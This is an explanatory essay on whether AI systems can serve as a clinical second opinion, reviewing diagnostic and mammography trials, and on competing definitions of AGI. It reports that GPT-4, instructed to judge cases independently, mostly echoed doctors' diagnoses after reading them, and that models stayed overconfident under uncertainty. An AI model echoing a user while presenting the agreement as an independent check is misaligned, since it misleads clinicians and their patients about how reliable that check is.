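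Newer systems also do well when they work alone. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes a system that simulates a panel of experts and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The peer-reviewed study took place under simulated conditions, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Mortani Barbosa, Ferber and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* that language-model agents correctly diagnosed between 86.1 and 91.7 per cent of 546 emergency admissions. The admissions covered only 12 diseases, far fewer than an emergency department handles.

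### What doctors do with the advice

Giving doctors an accurate model doesn't automatically make them more accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a study published in 2026, tested whether a better way of consulting the model would help. They wrote instructions that told GPT-4 to analyse a case by itself, then set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticise each suggestion. They randomly assigned 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, to one of two groups:

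- In the second-opinion group, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then consulted the AI and could revise their answers.
- In the AI-first group, 27 doctors could see the AI's analysis before giving any answer of their own.

Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from. They gave points for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

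| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as a second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between 75 and 85 per cent is good evidence that the AI helped, because the doctors were randomly assigned to groups. The difference between 75 and 82 per cent is weaker evidence, because it compares the second-opinion group's scores before and after consulting the AI. Some of those doctors might have improved just by looking at the case again, and no group took a second look without the AI. The three scores that involved AI were too close for the trial to distinguish reliably.

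Everett and colleagues also looked separately at the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of an answer that would affect a patient. After doctors consulted the AI as a second opinion, their scores on these parts rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent. All but one of the 12 falls were by a single point out of four. That is a good result on average, but a hospital would also want to know how serious the new mistakes were, which a marking scheme can't show.

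### An adviser that had read the doctor's answer

Doctors in the second-opinion group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. To check whether it did, the researchers sampled 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's supposedly independent diagnoses with the three that a doctor had given. The AI's list included all three in 1 of 29 cases (3 per cent) when it had not seen any doctor's answers, and in 14 of 29 (48 per cent) when it had. Complete overlap in the recommended next steps also rose, from 24 to 52 per cent.

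Two competent judges who assess the same patient independently will sometimes agree, but the 3 per cent figure suggests that they will rarely match completely. On these figures, about 13 of the 14 matches occurred because the AI had read the doctor's answers. It may sometimes have had good reason to adopt them, as a colleague might when persuaded by a suggestion, but even then its agreement was no longer a separate check on the doctor. In the formula for shared errors, reading the doctor's answers raises the correlation.

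Repeating the doctor's diagnoses also leaves the AI less room to suggest new ones. The system was set to offer five diagnoses, so if it repeated the doctor's three, it could add only two that she hadn't thought of. Yet 97 per cent of the doctors in this group said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own diagnoses, and some of that confidence was probably unjustified.

This exploratory analysis used a small sample from only two of the six written cases, and another language model judged whether two diagnoses meant the same thing. The researchers did not report how often the repeated diagnoses were wrong. Still, the difference is very large, and it appeared even though the model had been told to ignore the doctor's answers.

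Showing the doctor the AI's analysis first keeps the AI's opinion independent but makes hers less so. The AI-first group still scored 8.9 per cent better on the final diagnosis and next steps than the second-opinion group. On these cases the AI was more accurate than the doctors, so relying on it would raise their scores even if they judged its advice poorly. The same reliance would make them less accurate when the AI was wrong. Sánchez cites an experiment in which people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were incorrect, and another in which bad advice misled even doctors trained in the use of AI. Neither of Everett's groups tested the obvious remedy, in which the doctor and the AI each commit to an answer before seeing the other's.

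### Who can spot bad advice

Specialists seem able to catch many of a model's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical language model. General cardiologists judged that 6.5 per cent of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning details it had made up or assumed. The cardiologists usually spotted these, and assessments they made with AMIE's help had fewer errors overall.

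The results were less reassuring in Kenyan primary care, where the clinicians had less specialist training. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which a model had commented on the clinician's notes. Its guidance on managing the patient matched local guidelines 99 per cent of the time. But it made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 consultations, a risk in the clinician's first notes was completely gone from the final version. A hospital that saw only the 99 per cent figure would have had little idea that the benefits and harms were this close.

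The two studies defined errors differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The people who most need a second opinion may also gain the most from a good one, but they are often the least able to tell when it is wrong. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for the others. In one case, 85 per cent of the students with a model got it right and none of the students without one did. That result probably reflects the model's ability more than the students' reasoning.

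Over time, using an AI adviser might also make doctors' own first opinions worse. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who examine the bowel for growths called adenomas. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. If the effect is real, studies that measure only how doctors perform with AI will miss it.

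### One radiologist instead of two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, so a second opinion is routine. A Swedish trial used AI to decide which women needed one. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give the protocol:

1. An AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its developers had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations got each score.
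2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that scored 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images once without the AI's marks on suspicious areas and then again with them.
4. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region.
5. Radiologists were to call back women in the top 1 per cent of risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

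In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In both groups, they could take difficult cases to a joint meeting.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. They followed the women to count *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The raw counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

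| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer given the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists also made 44.3 per cent fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 compared with 83,231).

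ecancer presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12 per cent reduction, but it could be chance. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, and the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer with AI to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to show that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, and it succeeded.

The improvement in sensitivity should also be interpreted with care. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by much more, so many of the extra cancers must have been slower-growing. Finding these early might save lives, or it might lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or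 this kind of overdiagnosis.

Of these studies, this trial comes closest to testing whether AI can substitute for a second opinion. For about nine in ten women, an AI score and one radiologist replaced two radiologists, which reduced the work without increasing false alarms. The most worrying kind of agreement is when the AI and the radiologist both miss a cancer, and the trial ruled out a large increase in such cases. A radiologist still read every examination and remained responsible for it.

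The AI's mistakes probably overlapped only partly with the radiologists'. Its developers had trained it partly on old mammograms showing cancers that radiologists had missed. In earlier studies, the same version had given its top score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers at the screening that missed them. But radiologists in the trial could see the AI's score before they read the images, so the two judgements were not separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. This arrangement detects more of the errors the radiologists share, but it does not reduce the amount they have to read.

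Hardly anyone says Transpara understands cancer. It also lacks functional understanding, because it can't explain why a tumour spreads or predict what would change if the patient were on a different drug. Yet the evidence for it as a second reader is stronger than for any of the language models above. This supports the indifferentists on narrow tasks with common cases, but not on a puzzling thyroid patient, for whom nobody has 100,000 similar cases. Even for mammograms, the result comes from one country, one make of machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

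### What happened to the patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a full medical degree and often have no senior colleague available. The researchers randomly chose 52 of the 103 officers to use the model, which commented on their notes during the consultation. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

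Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it, but the mix of patients from the 16 clinics differed between the two groups. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, with a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Any benefit is therefore probably small. The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The model cost about four US cents per patient, so if that estimate is right, each failure avoided cost around eight dollars in model fees.

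The officers' work did improve. Reviewers of 2,000 consultations found that officers with the model more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. This might not have shown up in the patients' health for at least two reasons. Most patients had infections or other common illnesses, and about 98 per cent avoided treatment failure with or without the model, which left few failures to prevent. The officers also often disregarded good advice. A panel examined 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and rated 92 per cent of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of these cases and ignored it in 23.2 per cent. The panel thought their response was justified in 28.4 per cent. People in Berger's datasets had also tended to reject good advice from AI.

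*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that in any such trial, researchers can fairly easily trace a change in the quality of notes to the model, but patients care more about outcomes like death, which depend on many other things. Simulations for the Kenyan trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in rare outcomes such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

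Trials are also slow compared with AI development. Agweyu and colleagues published theirs in June 2026 but enrolled patients between April and July 2025. The doctors in Everett's study used GPT-4 the winter before that. Current models may well give better advice, but it won't help patients much if clinicians continue to disregard it.

### Patients who consult a model themselves

Many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms without involving a doctor. According to Hi-News.ru's *Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз, хотя знает больше врачей* (2026), a large study by Oxford researchers found that members of the public were no better at identifying a medical problem when they used a chatbot. The article attributes this to how people talked to the models, not to gaps in the models' medical knowledge. A doctor knows which details to ask for. Someone with a racing pulse might never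 mention that her eyes have changed, and a model that doesn't ask would then miss the best clue to Graves' disease.

A chatbot that asks the questions might do better. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. The doctors corrected or added to up to six of the conversations, but never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance. The study, which Google's parent company funded, had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients were better off. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could be as high as about 3 per cent.

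## Does it matter whether the system counts as AGI?

None of these medical studies examined whether its system was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Elsewhere, people often argue about whether AGI has arrived. Many of them accept the same test results but disagree because they mean different things by the term.

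### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, so a system that needed enormous amounts of data to learn a thousand skills may not impress him. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five kinds of definition:

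| What the definition counts | Are current models AGI? |
|---|---|
| Performance on a set of tasks | Yes |
| Position on a scale of depth and breadth, such as Google DeepMind's | No |
| Profile across human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Ability to replace human workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |

One person did all the scoring. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some of these verdicts may be out of date. Definitions based on task performance are easy to satisfy, because whoever claims that a system meets them can pick the tasks.

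*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The abilities to be tested are fixed in advance as ten domains from research on human intelligence tests, each worth 10 per cent of the score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing new long-term memories.

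Even then, the total depends on how one combines the domains. A plain average lets mathematics make up for memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects that general intelligence means adequacy in every domain, since a person with an extreme deficit in one usually functions badly. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore varies an exponent that controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. A power mean does this:

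$$\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score in domain *i*, from 0 to 1. GPT-5 gets 57 per cent with *p* = 1, which gives the plain average, and 49 per cent with *p* = ½. Its total approaches zero as *p* does, because one of its ten scores is zero.

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in yet another sense, to describe a correlation. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). In the same paper, one factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks among language models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among models from late 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. By this measure, models became less general as they became more capable. The samples were tiny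 (eight models, then four), and Krakauer calls the results preliminary.

### The case that AGI has arrived

In a 2026 comment in the journal Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from an informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They judge models as people judge each other, by conversation and problem-solving. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," they write, in a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes. Erika Johnson, in a summary for the university, describes their three tiers of evidence:

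- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

The four say that leading models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require breakthroughs, because few humans make any. Since they wrote, AI has solved major open problems in mathematics, including Erdős's unit distance problem, so it has arguably reached the superhuman tier too, at least in that field.

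They argue largely by rejecting proposed requirements for general intelligence. A general intelligence need not be perfect or master every task, since no person meets that standard. It need not work like a brain. It doesn't need a body, and they point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. It doesn't need goals of its own either, because the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. They also hold that having a world model requires only the ability to answer "what if" questions. Their claim is therefore largely about functional understanding. Someone who thinks genuine understanding requires a particular inner organisation, or consciousness, could accept all the evidence and still deny that the models genuinely understand.

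Daniel Story, a Daily Nous reader, noticed that the four define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred. Will Conner, another reader, thought it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals, and found the oracle comparison too hasty. Conner is right that the comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the oracle would fail OpenAI's definition, which requires autonomy, but might meet the San Diego one. Further tests of the oracle couldn't show which definition is correct. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the four for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because many people who hear "AGI" expect a machine that can run things unsupervised, which the four never claimed.

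### What the critics deny

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that AGI originally meant flexible competence under unfamiliar conditions, and that test scores are poor evidence of it because developers increasingly train models on the tests or on similar material. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) gives the example of a well-known programming benchmark. An audit found that leading models could reproduce some of its reference solutions from memory. Some models scored above 70 per cent on this benchmark, while comparable models scored only about 23 per cent on a newer test, which may also have been harder.

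Quattrociocchi and colleagues have more telling evidence about how models handle doubt. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement. The models usually stayed confident, even when the material included warnings about the uncertainty. Such overconfidence is a bad trait in an adviser, whatever it implies about AGI.

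Some of their other arguments have aged badly. They discount AI proofs of Erdős problems as recombinations of known techniques, and say some of these problems stayed open only because they were obscure, but the unit distance conjecture was not obscure. Their point that models depend on people to correct their work is also weaker now that a model has disproved that conjecture in a single attempt. They also cite forecasts of small economic gains from AI, but even a very intelligent system would produce small gains at first if businesses were slow to adopt it.

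The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. A shopper can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but not if she knows that convincing fakes are on sale. Likewise, good answers are stronger evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine whose makers set out to produce good answers. This is a reason to examine the machine more closely, but it doesn't settle whether the machine is intelligent.

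Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that statistical prediction of tokens is enough to explain what language models do, and that establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain. That standard is too strict. Firing neurons presumably explain everything a doctor says, and nobody concludes from this that she lacks intelligence.

### Breadth and the work of a second opinion

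A hospital can decide whether a system can substitute for a second opinion without settling whether it counts as AGI, because neither claim implies the other. Calling a system AGI is a claim about the breadth of its abilities, while the hospital's question is about one kind of case, the errors the system makes on it, and the people who use its advice.

A model that scored 100 per cent on Hendrycks's scale would match a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults can't diagnose Graves' disease. A stricter definition might require expert ability at 95 per cent of 1,000 tasks, but the model could still fail 50, including thyroid disease. Even expert accuracy on thyroid disease wouldn't be enough to show understanding. In Everett's trial, GPT-4 outscored the doctors but still tended to repeat their diagnoses after reading them.

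The mammography program, on the other hand, can't hold a conversation, so it would fail the lowest of the three tiers. It still replaced the second radiologist for about nine women in ten. A missing ability may also be irrelevant to the job. An endocrinologist who could no longer form new memories would score zero in one of Hendrycks's domains but might interpret a blood test as well as before.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows how the inference from a general score to a particular use breaks down. Its main example is a law firm that wants an AI system to draft memos for lawyers to review. The firm tests the system on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about periods of notice. In the paper's invented results, serious defects remain after review in one memo about termination clauses and 18 about periods of notice. Both topics belong to employment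 law, so a single score for legal ability would have hidden the difference.

He also gives the real case of legal research tools that companies advertised as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Researchers tested two of the leading ones, and both hallucinated on more than 17 per cent of queries.

A system with a better general score could make errors that are harder to catch. Suppose weaker systems mostly invent legal cases, which any reviewer can look up, while stronger ones mostly leave out a case that matters, with nothing in the memo to alert the reviewer. The stronger system would make fewer errors, but a larger share of them would reach the client. Reynolds recommends that the firm test the whole arrangement, including its lawyers, on the firm's own requests. The firm then doesn't need to know whether the model has general legal ability, and a good result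 wouldn't show that it does.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) similarly suggests asking which concrete tasks a system performs reliably and what kinds of agency people tacitly attribute to it. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the useful question is which parts of human competence a system replicates, scales up or bypasses.

### AGI as a milestone

In 2025, some commentators called OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, that declaring that AGI had arrived would have no practical consequences. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that it worked and had immediate effects on the world. No particular level of AI ability has that kind of significance, they argue, and new technologies take decades to spread through an economy.

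Each common way of defining AGI has a flaw. OpenAI's charter defines it by performance at economic work, which depends on the world as well as on the system. No matter how capable an AI system is, it can't outperform medical researchers if nobody lets it run experiments on people. Definitions that require humanlike internals are hard to test, and AI may transform society long before it meets them. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that score well on the benchmarks without being useful.

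Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people let it do. A hospital applies this distinction when it lets a model comment on a diagnosis but not prescribe. They expect business incentives and regulation to lead companies to keep people in charge, but this is less certain. Danks told Johnson that developers are already building systems that can affect the world dramatically without a human in between. The forecast of slow adoption could also be wrong, since AI can run on computers that businesses already own.

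### When breadth is the right question

The AGI label has had legal force. From 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed. According to press reports in 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, which is a poor measure of intelligence. In October 2025 they added an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI.

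On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. The announcement doesn't mention the clause, but the licence and payments now run to fixed dates instead of depending on whether AGI has been reached. Other contracts or laws could still depend on the label, and Aguilera Briones warns that whoever sets the definition then has considerable power. A lawyer dealing with such a clause has to ask whether a system is AGI, and should use the definition in the clause.

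Breadth can also make an adviser better. A program that reads only mammograms can't point out that a woman's racing pulse and weight loss suggest a thyroid problem. A model trained on many diseases might, and it might also recognise that a case lies outside its competence. Broad knowledge doesn't guarantee this, though, and the news-source experiment suggests that models can be poor at recognising the limits of their knowledge. A hospital can test this directly by including cases that the system should decline. If the hospital wants one model for twenty jobs, general scores can help it choose which models to try, but it would still have to test them on each job.

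Governments planning for changes in employment need to know how broad AI's abilities are, because a trial of one mammography program can't show how many other jobs AI could do. Hendrycks and colleagues say their AGI score doesn't directly predict automation either. Governments need evidence of how many paid tasks AI can do reliably, what it costs, and how quickly employers adopt it.

Large-scale risk depends on a system's dangerous abilities and its autonomy, and no test of second opinions measures either. Whether the system counts as AGI is also a poor guide, because the San Diego definition leaves autonomy out and a system could be dangerous at one thing while failing at many others. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio takes roughly this view in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless': Godfather Of AI* (2026). He doubts that AGI will be the next big breakthrough, because AI's abilities are so uneven,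 but warns that AI may already have dangerous capabilities. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model should therefore ask what harm the model could do, and how much it could do without anyone's approval.
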